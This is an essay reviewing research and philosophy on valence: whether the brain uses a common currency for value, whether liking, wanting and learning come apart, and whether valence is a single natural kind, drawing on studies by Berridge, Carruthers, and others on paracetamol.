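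The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that some trade-offs are too easy for the values to be incommensurable. In his example, a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection accepts a treatment that raises her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. Walasek and Brown reply that rules without any trade-off can also produce systematic choices. For example, she might simply ignore tiny risks. Such rules have a harder time explaining the choices of Slimani and colleagues' participants. The price they asked rose steadily, and faster and faster, as the shocks got stronger, and a rule with one cut-off for pain and one for money would not produce that curve.

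### Neurons for value or for preference

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but they doubt that it usually does. By "value" they mean a number that represents how much an item is worth, regardless of what else is available. They think neuroscientists have been too quick to interpret activity in the orbitofrontal cortex as value.

Many OFC neurons fail this test. Tremblay and Schultz (1999) found that neurons in monkeys responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence shows that responses depend on the alternatives. When researchers present two options one after the other, activity during the second tends to follow the difference between them. Hayden and Niv take this as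 a sign that the neurons register the result of a comparison rather than supply the values for it.

The neurons might instead be adjusting to the range of rewards, because no neuron can fire fast enough to represent the value of everything from a raisin to a house on a fixed scale. Hayden and Niv consider this explanation but find a preference code simpler. Range adjustment would still allow a common currency for the options available to the animal at the time. Slimani and colleagues' participants might similarly have had a common currency that lasted for one set of offers.

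Neurons that seem to encode an amount may also encode which item is on offer. Rich and Wallis (2016) could tell from OFC activity whether a monkey was looking at a picture worth 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice. Each amount had its own two pictures, so Hayden and Niv suggest that the OFC might have represented four different outcomes without placing them in order.

They propose that animals learn what to do directly, instead of learning values. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal could learn to take the third action every time, so that its tendencies to take the four actions might end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but these numbers do not show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

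Palminteri and colleagues (2015) found a mistake that fits this account. Their participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When then offered the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to choose the one from the second pair, although it never won anything. People would make this mistake if they had learned to take that option whenever it appeared and to leave the other. Value learning could also explain the choice, contrary to what Hayden and Niv say, if people valued each outcome relative to what was normal in its pair, so that escaping a punishment counted as a success and missing a win counted as a failure.

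Direct learning may also need a common currency. In Hayden and Niv's version, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action when the outcome is better than it expected. If the outcome is a sip of juice and a puff of air in the face, the brain has to determine whether the combination was better or worse than expected. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that such models in a sense presuppose a common currency for rewards, though it doesn't have to be stable or consistent. Their proposal would then remove the currency from the moment of choice but keep it in learning. It also applies most naturally to choices an animal has made many times, and the woman with the bad knee may never have chosen between this beach and this book before.

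### Rewards that keep their identity

Rolls takes a middle position. He thinks the brain scales rewards so that it can compare them, but never converts them into a single currency. In *Emotion and reasoning in human decision making* (2019), he proposes that each person has a separate value function for each kind of reward and punishment, and attributes differences in personality to differences in these functions. One person might be very sensitive to praise and another to food. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, the OFC represents how much each reward is worth on a continuous scale, and the vmPFC is involved in choosing.

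Rolls models a choice as a contest between groups of neurons. Each group represents one option, excites itself and suppresses the others, so the group with the strongest input usually wins. Random variation in firing explains why people sometimes choose differently when nothing has changed. The winning group still represents a specific reward, such as food or warmth.

This works for single rewards without conversion. Food worth 5 beats water worth 3. But suppose the alternative to the food is a place with both water worth 3 and warmth worth 3. If each reward competes separately, the food still wins, 5 to 3. If the animal prefers the place, the values of water and warmth must have combined somewhere. Perhaps both feed into the neurons that represent the place, and their total input exceeds the food's. That total would be a common currency in Sripada's sense, even if the OFC continued to represent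 water and warmth separately. McNamee and colleagues' results suggest such an arrangement, with specific codes in the medial OFC and a shared one above it.

### How to tell value from its rivals

Hayden and Niv propose a test that also relies on adding rewards together. A monkey learns that each of two pictures means 0.1 ml of juice and that a third means 0.2 ml. The researchers then show the monkey the first two pictures together for the first time. If its OFC neurons encode value, they should respond as they do to the third picture. If they encode which item is on offer, there is no reason to expect a match, because the combination is new. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run this test.

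A test for a common currency would need different kinds of reward, because with juice alone, neurons could pass by encoding the amount of liquid. Researchers could use the monkey's choices to find an amount of juice that it likes exactly as much as a smaller drink plus some warmth, then check whether the two offers evoke the same response. If the neurons encode a common currency, the responses should still match when researchers add a puff of air to one offer and remove enough juice from the other to keep them equally attractive. If Rolls is right about the OFC, its neurons should still respond differently to the two offers, and only the neurons involved in choosing might respond to both alike. Presenting each offer alone would make it less likely that a match came from a comparison or a planned movement.

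Hayden and Niv's other test is to change which options people choose without changing what the options are worth. Researchers can make people more likely to choose a snack by repeatedly drawing their attention to it. After this training, a value signal should stay the same, while a preference signal should rise. Hayden and Niv report that activity does change in areas associated with value, particularly the OFC. But the training may have made the snack worth more to people, and Hayden and Niv acknowledge that nobody can rule this out if choices are the only measure of worth. Researchers could also ask people how much they enjoy eating the snack, but the answers would help only if the same quantity underlies both their enjoyment and their choices.

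## Whether valence splits into several processes

People usually choose things they enjoy, and they expect to enjoy things that have pleased them before. According to the single-process claim, this is because one quantity underlies liking, wanting and learning. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson think these are three processes that normally work together but can occur separately. Liking is the pleasure of having something, wanting is the motivation to approach it and work for it, and learning is updating what to expect from it. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette without expecting to enjoy it much, and then barely enjoy it.

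### Separating liking from wanting

How much a rat eats is a poor measure of its pleasure, because a rat has to want food before it will eat it. Berridge instead puts a flavored liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube and counts its facial reactions. Sweet tastes make rats, monkeys and human babies lick their lips or stick out their tongues, and bitter tastes make them gape. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that these reactions track pleasure even when eating and choice do not. But an animal might make these faces without any conscious feeling.

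In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge did too, until he and his colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the accumbens and dorsal striatum of rats. As Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, these rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they showed the normal signs of liking when sugar water entered their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. A drug that makes food tastier without acting on dopamine increased their liking reactions, even though they wanted nothing.

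Raising dopamine made rats pursue and eat more food but did not make them like it more. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine makes rewards attractive but is not responsible for pleasure or reward learning. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a later review, also reports that changes in dopamine do not reliably alter liking in animals or people.

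Some researchers think that dopamine affects effort more than attraction. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments in which changing dopamine altered how hard animals would work for their preferred food, but not which food they preferred when neither took effort to get. If these researchers are right, "wanting" may be the wrong name for what dopamine does, but dopamine's role would still be separate from liking.

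Drugs can increase liking when they act on a few small sites in the brain, which Berridge's group calls hedonic hotspots. One, in the rat's accumbens, is about a cubic millimetre in volume. Stimulating opioid receptors there roughly triples liking reactions to sugar. Elsewhere in the accumbens, the same stimulation makes rats eat more without making them like sugar more. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes another hotspot, where an opioid drug raised liking reactions to 173% of their usual level and cut signs of disgust to 36%. At a neighbouring site, the same drug reduced liking to 61% but did not significantly change disgust. A drop in liking without a significant change in disgust is compatible with a single scale from disgust to liking, since sugar that tastes less good than usual may still taste good.

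Rolls doubts that wanting and liking need separate explanations. On his theory, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and the same specification makes an animal work for a reward and produces an emotion when the reward arrives. Evolution would then have to specify each reward only once, and the shared specification may explain why animals usually like what they want. But the same goals could still drive two mechanisms, one for wanting and one for liking, and a drug or injury could then change one without the other.

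### Rats that seek out a shock

If wanting can change independently of liking, it should be possible to make an animal want something that hurts. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, made neurons in the central amygdala of rats sensitive to light and switched them on with a laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Over three days, these rats took about 14 shocks a session, while control rats took about 2. They also sought out a sound they had heard near the rod. When the laser was off but the rod still gave shocks, the rats touched it only two or three times.

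The shocks probably still hurt, because the rats often flinched when they touched the rod. Pain relief also would not explain the group's earlier finding that stimulating the central amygdala during fear training made rats more fearful. That finding fits Berridge's idea that the same circuit can produce desire or fear, depending on its mode.

The rats don't seem to have put up with the shocks just to get the laser, although *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* found that rats would lick an empty bottle to have their central amygdala stimulated. Some of Nguyen and Berridge's rats never worked for the laser by itself and were still drawn to the rod. Any rat could also have received the laser without a shock by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but none did.

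Nguyen and Berridge go further and suggest that the shocks made the rod more attractive. Their evidence is that the laser did not make rats touch a harmless dummy rod more often. But the stimulated rats touched the dummy 18 to 20 times, more often than they touched the rod that shocked them. Control rats touched the dummy about 26 times. The laser may therefore have worked mostly by keeping the shocks from deterring the rats.

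A test with a barrier gives better evidence of attraction. Stimulated rats climbed over the barrier to reach the rod and took a shock 10 to 12 times a session, compared with about once for controls. But controls also crossed about six times without touching the rod, so the total was about 13 crossings for stimulated rats and 7 for controls. The attraction to the rod therefore seems real but weaker than the number of shocks suggests. Nguyen and Berridge acknowledge that the rats may have wanted the rod itself and not the shocks. Either way, how much the rats liked touching the rod did not determine whether they approached it.

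### Liking and wanting in people

The human evidence is weaker because it depends largely on self-reports. Terry Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which reducing dopamine lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted rewards but not how much they liked them. They also cite studies in which patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about rewards. But the disease usually depletes dopamine less in the accumbens than in the dorsal striatum, so these patients are not closely comparable to rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine in both.

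In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as wanting without conscious desire or pleasure. The users may instead have felt an effect too faint to recognise, although the dose did not measurably affect their heart or blood pressure.

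Other results do connect dopamine with how people feel. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes gambling experiments in which people became happier when an outcome was better than expected and less happy when it was worse. A drug that boosts dopamine made these swings larger. This makes it hard to argue that dopamine has no effect on how good people feel, but it doesn't contradict the studies of taste, since happiness after a win may differ from the pleasure of a milkshake.

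### Reward, expectation and surprise

Learning introduces another quantity that can be positive or negative. In temporal-difference learning, a standard model, an animal estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Punishments count as negative, and distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. As *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains, the animal learns by comparing its estimates at neighbouring moments. The result of the comparison is the prediction error, δ:

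δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *r* is the current reward, *V(s)* is the value the animal expected from its previous situation, and *V(s′)* is the value it expects from its new one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things are going better than expected, so the animal raises its estimate *V(s)*.

Suppose the woman with the bad knee is walking to the beach. Each step hurts (*r* = −1), but she expects the swim to make the outing worth 4. She sees that the sea is calmer than she hoped and raises her estimate to 8. With γ = 0.9, her prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 4 = +2.2. The table shows three other moments.

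| Moment | Reward now, *r* | Expected before, *V(s)* | Expected after, *V(s′)* | Surprise, δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her knee hurts and she sees a calm sea | −1 | +4 | +8 | +2.2 |
| Her knee hurts and she sees a crowded beach | −1 | +4 | +3 | −2.3 |
| She is eating a sweet before a dental appointment and learns it will be worse than she feared | +1 | −5 | −8 | −1.2 |
| She is eating the sweet and learns it will be milder than she feared | +1 | −5 | −2 | +4.2 |

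In this example, reward, expectation and surprise never all have the same sign. A "positive" signal in a brain scan taken as she looked at the calm sea could reflect her expectations or her surprise, but not the pain in her knee. If everything went as she expected, her surprise (δ) would be zero, however much her knee hurt or she looked forward to the swim.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the discovery in the 1990s that many dopamine neurons behave like the prediction error δ. In monkeys, 55–80% of the recorded neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, fired less when an expected reward did not come, and did not change their firing when a reward came as expected. Dopamine can also cause learning. An animal that already knows that one cue predicts a reward normally learns nothing about a second cue presented with the first,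 because it already expects the reward. Rats did learn about the second cue when researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons.

Wanting is therefore harder to separate from learning than from liking. Dopamine seems to be involved both in wanting rewards and in learning about them, although some learning does not need it, since the rats without dopamine still learned to dislike a taste. Dopamine in the accumbens also rises as animals approach a reward they fully expect, which looks more like wanting than surprise, but Dudhabhate and Costa note that a small change to the model can also produce this rise.

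### Wanting what was always disgusting

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) set out to separate wanting from learned value. Whenever a lever came out of the wall, they squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into rats' mouths. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing.

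The researchers then gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they were short of salt, a state they had never been in. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt. The rats approached it at once, and sniffed and nibbled it, although such salty water had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

If the rats had relied only on the lever's learned value, they would have avoided the lever until they tasted the salt again. The salt would then have been better than expected, and the positive prediction error (δ) would gradually have raised the lever's value. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains such instant changes by letting the body's current state alter a cue's value. If the salt lever had a learned value of −5 and the shortage of salt added 8, the lever would immediately be worth +3.

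The experiment rules out the idea that wanting is just a record of past pleasures. But the rats needed to remember that this lever meant salt, so their wanting depended on learning. The experiment also does not separate wanting from liking, because more than 80% of the rats made liking faces near the end of the lever's appearance, and they liked the salt when they tasted it again later that day. The shock-rod experiment is better evidence that wanting and liking are separate.

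It is also unclear whether dopamine caused the change. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not affect rats' appetite for salt. Chemicals in the accumbens can nonetheless change wanting within moments. In *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, an injection of a stress-related chemical or amphetamine made rats press a lever much more while they heard a sound associated with sugar. Each burst lasted about a minute before the rats returned to their usual rate.

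### What makes people happy and what they choose

Reward, expectation and surprise may all contribute to how people feel. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* uses an established equation that predicts happiness during gambling from a weighted sum of safe rewards, the average payoffs of the gambles people chose, and the resulting prediction errors, with recent events weighted most heavily. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* proposes that mood depends mainly on the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes.

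Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, tested whether the quantities that guide people's choices also determine their happiness. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. They could see how many points each car would earn them if it won, but had to learn from experience which car won more often. The points were set at random, so they did not help predict the winner. Every three or four races, participants rated their happiness.

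Suppose a participant thinks her car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. Her surprise at the win is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. Her surprise at the number of points is 10 − 8 = 2 if the prize is 10 points and 90 − 72 = 18 if it is 90. Participants' happiness tracked surprise at winning or losing much more closely than surprise at the points. Yet when they chose a car, they gave about equal weight to the prize and the chance of winning.

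The size of the prize affected people's choices much more than their happiness afterwards, which counts against the single-process claim. But people may enjoy winning a race and care little about points. Thirsty people playing for juice might be happier with a large glass than a small one.

### What "valence" names

A researcher who says that an event has positive valence could mean that it is pleasant now, promises something good, is better than expected or attracts people. In *Levels of Valence*, Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013) trace the term to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who used it for the forces that draw people towards desirable objects and drive them away from undesirable ones. Lewin's meaning is closer to wanting something than to liking it.

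The philosopher Giovanna Colombetti (2005), in *Appraising valence*, finds that emotion researchers use "valence" in many ways. Sometimes it describes a whole emotion and sometimes only one aspect of it, and she warns against confusing the two. Anger, for instance, usually feels unpleasant but often makes people approach whoever angered them, and calling it "negative" hides this difference. More careful language would solve that problem, but Colombetti also questions whether emotions and their aspects divide into mutually exclusive opposites at all. If they do not, the claim that valence is bipolar is doubtful however carefully researchers define their terms.

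Shuman and colleagues think people evaluate events in several ways, each with its own valence. Someone on a diet who eats her flatmate's cake might find it delicious but bad for her goals. She might also think that taking it was wrong, and not something the person she wants to be would do. Shuman and colleagues call these evaluations "micro-valences" and argue that they differ in kind. But they also propose a "macro-valence", which combines the micro-valences into a common currency for making choices.

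Evidence that liking, wanting and learning can occur separately doesn't rule out a common currency. The brain could still combine them into one final total, as it could with signals from the separate cells for good and bad, but it might also act on each of them without calculating a total.

### A single signal for control

Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, argues in his *Valence series* that the brain has a single final signal, which he calls valence. He thinks many brain systems contribute to it. Suppose a woman thinks of opening a window. If the signal is positive, the thought persists and she may get up. If it is negative, her brain discards the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that either keeps swimming in one direction or tumbles and sets off in a new one.

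Byrnes treats pleasure as a separate signal that helps determine valence. Someone who is cold may not enjoy climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater, but the thought of getting the sweater has positive valence, which is why she goes. Byrnes also assigns valence to thoughts rather than activities, so a person with mixed feelings about the gym may have a positive thought about keeping a New Year's resolution and a negative one about a cold, smelly room. In the shock-rod experiment, the thought of approaching the rod would have positive valence for the rats even if touching it hurt.

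Byrnes says it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. But if every action counts as a sign of positive valence, actions can't be evidence that the signal exists. His claim is still testable, because he says that real neurons carry the signal and that it controls which thoughts persist. In this essay he supports it mainly by arguing that the brain is a certain kind of learning system, and he cites no recordings of the signal. If he is right, valence would be a common currency at the moment of choice but not a single process, because the signal that determines choices would be different from the one underlying enjoyment.

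Researchers could look for a common valence signal in the ventral pallidum, which *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes as a final common path for the brain's reward circuits, or in the vmPFC, where activity tracks subjective value. They could make a drink more attractive to a rat by injecting an opioid into a hotspot, by raising dopamine, or by teaching the rat that food follows the drink. They would adjust each method until the rat chose the drink over the same alternative equally often. If the processes feed into a common signal, some group of neurons should respond equally in all three cases, and silencing it should make the drink less attractive in all three. If the processes stay separate, silencing any one group should remove only one source of attraction.

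Nguyen and Berridge's rats would provide a harder test, because they reached for the rod and then jerked away. If one signal controls both movements, it should change sign between them. If jerking away is only a reflex that bypasses the signal, the signal could stay positive throughout. If researchers instead found one group of neurons driving the rat towards the rod and another driving it away, with nothing combining the two before the rat moved, that would be good evidence that wanting and disliking remain separate until the rat acts.

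## Whether valence is a single natural kind

If liking can change while wanting stays the same, and separate neurons respond to good and bad events, "valence" may be one word for several different things, as "jade" is. People long treated jade as a single stone, but it is two minerals with different chemistry, jadeite and nephrite. Gold is what philosophers call a natural kind. Every piece consists of atoms with 79 protons, so a chemist who learns the melting point of one pure piece knows it for the rest.

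Psychology needs a looser standard. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths asks whether a category's members are similar enough for one scientific theory to explain them all, and he thinks emotions are not. Scarantino examines a rival proposal by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who agrees that categories such as fear and anger are not natural kinds but thinks "core affect", a combination of pleasantness and arousal, is more likely to be one.

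The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. Robins share a red breast, a song and a way of nesting because they breed with one another, but a robin without the red breast is still a robin. Carruthers thinks affective states form such a cluster. Most of them begin when the brain appraises something as good or bad for the animal. The appraisal then changes the body, prepares a movement and produces valence.

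In *Valence and Value*, Carruthers (2018) argues that valence is a single kind. If he is right, much of what researchers learn about the pleasantness of smells should also hold for music. If valence is instead more than one kind under the same name, they will have to study the pleasantness of smells and music separately.

### Carruthers's three arguments

Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, finds three arguments in Carruthers's paper:

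- One network of brain regions responds to pleasant and unpleasant things of many kinds, including things that people only imagine.
- The same interventions change different feelings. Paracetamol, for example, seems to reduce both physical and emotional pain.
- People use valence to choose between unlike things, such as a film and a meal, which they could not do if the two pleasures had nothing in common.

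Barlassina accepts the conclusion but says that the arguments may not be conclusive.

The network consists of the front of the insula, the striatum, and parts of the middle of the frontal lobe. These regions respond to many kinds of event, but that could be because they track salience or because they contain separate cells for good and bad. Carruthers's 2023 paper also weakens the argument. It describes largely distinct networks for positive and negative valence, which would support treating pleasantness and unpleasantness as two kinds unless something else unites them.

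The argument from choice also has a gap. People can compare the brightness of a light with the loudness of a sound, even though brightness and loudness are different kinds, and they may choose between options without giving each one a total value.

Carruthers could instead argue that valence is a single kind because of the roles it plays. In his 2023 paper he gives it three: it guides choices between imagined options, drives learning when an outcome is better or worse than expected, and draws attention to things that matter. If one state played all three roles, that would be a good reason to call it a kind. But liking, wanting and learning can occur separately, as in the rats that sought out a shock.

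Carruthers replies that an appraisal can directly trigger an urge to approach or flee, without any pleasure or displeasure. The rats' attraction to the rod could be such an urge. On this view, valence can still be a single kind, but researchers cannot assume that it explains a choice. They would first have to show that the animal was not acting on an urge that bypassed valence, which makes the argument from choice harder to support.

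### Paracetamol

The argument from interventions is the easiest to test. DeWall and colleagues (2010) found that people who took paracetamol (acetaminophen) reported less day-to-day social pain. In a second experiment, the drug reduced the response to rejection in the front of the insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, two areas that also respond to the unpleasantness of physical pain.

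This suggests that physical and social pain have something in common, but it isn't evidence about pleasure. Durso, Luttrell and Way tested both positive and negative valence in *Over-the-Counter Relief from Pains and Pleasures Alike*. They gave students either 1,000 mg of paracetamol or a placebo, without telling them which, and waited an hour for the drug to reach the brain. The students then rated 40 pictures from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive), and rated how much emotion each picture made them feel.

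The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 77 and 81 people in the final analyses. The table shows the average ratings for both experiments combined, from the paper's 2014 manuscript.

| Pictures | Placebo | Paracetamol | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unpleasant | −3.75 | −3.35 | Yes |
| Moderately unpleasant | −1.90 | −1.68 | No |
| Neutral | +0.12 | 0.00 | No |
| Moderately pleasant | +1.55 | +1.25 | No |
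| Extremely pleasant | +3.19 | +2.59 | Yes |

The drug made the worst pictures seem about 11% less bad and the best ones about 19% less good. In the second experiment alone, the effect was significant for extremely pleasant pictures but not for extremely unpleasant ones, which is surprising for a painkiller. The drug also reduced the average emotion people reported from 5.29 to 4.74 on a scale from 0 to 10.

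An intervention can affect two different kinds of thing, as alcohol does when it slurs speech and blurs vision. The argument for a single kind is stronger if paracetamol does not change other judgements, so in the second experiment Durso and colleagues also asked how much blue each picture contained. The average answer was 3.42 with paracetamol and 3.38 with the placebo, so the drug did not simply make people give more moderate answers to every question.

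Even so, the results don't show that valence is a single axis. The drug made bad pictures seem less bad and good pictures less good, whereas shifting people towards the pleasant end of a single axis would have made the good pictures seem better. Reducing every placebo average by 14% and then subtracting 0.14 gives a value within 0.1 of each paracetamol average. The drug might have compressed one axis by 14%, or weakened separate signals for good and bad by the same proportion. It might also have reduced arousal, which would make all the pictures less moving.

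Carruthers's own account of affective states suggests another explanation. If an appraisal produces valence, bodily arousal and urges to act, a drug that weakened appraisals would weaken all three. The experiment would then be evidence that affective states share a mechanism. But that mechanism would act before valence is produced, so pleasantness and unpleasantness could still be different kinds of effect.

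Durso and colleagues suspect that the drug acts through the insula. They cite Berntson and colleagues (2011), who found that people with damage to the insula rated unpleasant pictures less negatively and pleasant ones less positively than people with damage elsewhere in the brain. This finding fits Carruthers's earlier idea of a shared network better than his later one, in which the front of the insula mostly handles negative valence.

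### Later studies of paracetamol

Later results are mixed. In *Acetaminophen Potentiates Fear Processing*, Gallup, Gagnon and colleagues (2021) gave 94 people paracetamol or a placebo before they evaluated snakes, spiders, handguns and hypodermic needles. Those who took the drug reacted more strongly to these threats. Gallup and colleagues conclude that paracetamol does not reduce emotion in general.

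Garrison, Mcdonald and colleagues, in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*, measured electrical activity from the scalps of 143 people as they looked at emotional pictures. The pictures produced the usual response, but acetaminophen, at the dose Durso and colleagues used, did not change it. A smaller experiment on social rejection with 72 students, *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses* (2021), also found no effect on those responses. Yet *Social pain*, a systematic review, reports that every acetaminophen study it covered found reduced social pain.

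Paracetamol may affect some parts of an emotional response and not others. In *A Social Analgesic?*, people read about good things happening to others. The drug significantly reduced the readers' own pleasure, but not their judgements of how positive the events were. Those judgements were also lower, though, so the drug may have affected them slightly.

Yerman and Barclay (2026), in *Behavioral Consequences of Blunting Fear With Acetaminophen*, found a different split, between how people behaved and how they said they felt. They had 260 people walk along a plank at a great height in virtual reality. Those on paracetamol typically stepped onto it after 11 seconds, compared with 13 for those on placebo, and walked about 24% faster. Their heart rates typically rose by 30 beats per minute instead of 35. But according to the supplementary results, they did not report significantly less fear (5.87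 against 6.23) or judge the walk to be significantly less scary. If the drug changed their behaviour without changing how unpleasant the walk was, it was not acting on valence.

These experiments used different materials and measures, so none closely repeats Durso and colleagues' experiment. Gallup and colleagues' result is the most damaging, because they also measured people's evaluations and found the opposite effect. Ratner, Kaczmarek and Hong describe the research on painkillers and emotion as "still in its infancy" and call for more work on how robust the findings are. For now, the paracetamol evidence gives Carruthers's argument little support.

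### One kind with two magnitudes

Valence could be a single kind without being a single axis. Carruthers now says that positive and negative valence "do not exist on a single representational dimension organized around a midpoint". He thinks they are two magnitudes on a common scale, and compares them to the rough sense of number that lets people and many animals tell which of two groups is larger without counting.

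Valence could be one kind even if the bipolarity claim is false. The pleasure of a swim and the pain of the walk there could be quantities of the same kind without the brain replacing them with a single total. Similarly, a room's length and width are both lengths and can be compared, but they are separate measurements. If the room is 7 metres long and 4 metres wide, the difference of 3 metres does not give its size.

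However, another part of Carruthers's paper fits a single axis better. He says that positive valence indicates an overall balance of valuable over disvaluable properties in a thing, and negative valence indicates the reverse. The outing to the beach, with 7 units of good and 4 of bad, should then have a positive valence of 3 and a negative valence of zero, which is a single point on a line from bad to good. Carruthers could reply that the woman can attend to the swim and the walk separately, since he thinks people can separate a thing's good and bad properties by shifting their attention. Her brain would then keep separate values for the parts of the outing, but only a balance for whatever she was attending to.

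### Evaluations and instructions

Carruthers is an evaluativist about valence. He thinks a pleasant experience represents its object as good and an unpleasant one represents its object as bad. A toothache, for example, represents the condition of the tooth as bad. Barlassina and Hayward think valence is instead an instruction about the experience itself. On their view, reflexive imperativism, a pleasant experience has the content "More of me!" and an unpleasant one has the content "Less of me!"

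Evaluativism and imperativism both make valence one kind, because each gives all pleasant and unpleasant experiences the same type of content. But evaluativism fits more easily with separate magnitudes for pleasantness and unpleasantness. A thing can be good in one way and bad in another, and an experience could represent both. On imperativism, the contents are instructions such as "More of me!" and "Less of me!", and nobody can obey both at once. It would therefore be natural for each experience to carry only one of them, with a strength that could be placed on a single axis. But a brain could still produce both instructions and resolve the conflict later.

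Barlassina's example of a general and a saint shows where the theories differ. Both have saved a village and feel proud as the villagers celebrate them. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint finds hers unpleasant because she believes that a servant of God should be humble. Barlassina argues that if pride represents the saint as good, evaluativism implies that she feels some pleasure along with her discomfort, whereas she feels none. On his view, her pride simply has the content "Less of me!"

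Carruthers replies that the saint appraises her achievement as good and her pride as very bad, so she has both positive and negative valence, as his theory of two magnitudes allows. Barlassina stipulates that she feels no pleasure, so the story can't show whether real people in her position would feel any. Researchers could ask people who are embarrassed by praise to rate their pleasure and discomfort separately, as Larsen and colleagues did with happiness and sadness at graduations.

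Carruthers also points out that people often find it hard to look away from a gruesome accident. He argues that if the unpleasantness were an instruction to have less of the experience, it should make them look away. Evaluativism explains the attraction more easily, because very bad things are as worth knowing about as very good ones. Barlassina could answer that attention follows the strength of an instruction and not its direction.

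On either theory, attention would depend on the size of valence but not its sign. This suggests a way to test whether valence has one dimension or two. If it has a single axis, an equally beautiful and horrible scene would have a valence of zero, so valence should draw no more attention to it than to a neutral scene. If the brain instead represents positive and negative magnitudes separately, it could add them, and the scene should be especially hard to ignore.

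### The case for separating valence from value

*Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, an unsigned abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, rejects the view that Carruthers and Barlassina share. It argues that they conflate two kinds: valence, the pleasant or unpleasant character of experiences, which is tied to particular senses, and value, an abstract quantity that the brain uses to compare options. On this account, the supposed valence code that works across the senses is a code for value.

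The abstract cites several signs that valence depends on the senses:

- In the lining of the nose, nerve cells have a patchy arrangement that is related to how pleasant smells are.
- Most of the brain activity that Chikazoe and colleagues linked to the valence of tastes was not shared with pictures.
- Within vision, the early visual areas respond differently to positive and negative items, but how they do so depends on the type of item.
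- People have trouble separating an item's colour from its valence. When they judge one, irrelevant changes in the other interfere, which suggests that they do not process the two independently.

The abstract's evidence that the shared code is for value is that the code appears in much the same regions as value signals in choices, including the vmPFC, the OFC and the ventral striatum.

But this overlap doesn't favour the abstract's conclusion over Carruthers's. He thinks valence *is* the brain's representation of value, so he would also expect the two to appear in the same places. The overlap is also only at the level of brain regions, and a single region can contain separate codes.

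The best reply to the rest of the evidence is that the signals tied to particular senses are causes or effects of valence. Valence itself could still be a single signal that the senses share. The nose has to detect a smell before the brain can appraise it, so cells there may respond differently to good and bad smells without representing either as good or bad. Colour could affect how people appraise a picture, which would explain the interference. Carruthers also says that valence alters perceptual processing, so he would expect traces of it in the visual cortex.

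Another problem for the two-kinds view is that it is unclear why the pleasantness of a taste and the pleasantness of a picture belong to one kind, valence, if they have different codes. A defender could say that they play similar roles in the mind. But then valence and value might also belong to one kind if their roles were similar enough.

Part of the disagreement is about what "valence" means. Carruthers thinks valence can be unconscious, so he would apply the term to an unfelt signal that guides choice. In the abstract, "valence" refers to the character of experiences. Whatever the signals are called, researchers can still ask whether the same signal makes a taste both pleasant and worth choosing.

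The two sides make different predictions about someone who is paid to drink something bitter. The payment makes the drink more worth having, but the taste may be as unpleasant as before. Researchers could first find a code shared by pleasant and unpleasant pictures and tastes, then measure it while people drink the bitter liquid for money. If the code moved towards the pleasant end as the payment rose, while ratings of the taste stayed the same, it would be a code for value. If it followed the taste regardless of the payment, it would be a code for pleasantness across the senses, as Carruthers thinks. The researchers would need to announce the payments days in advance, because pleasure at the news could also move the code.

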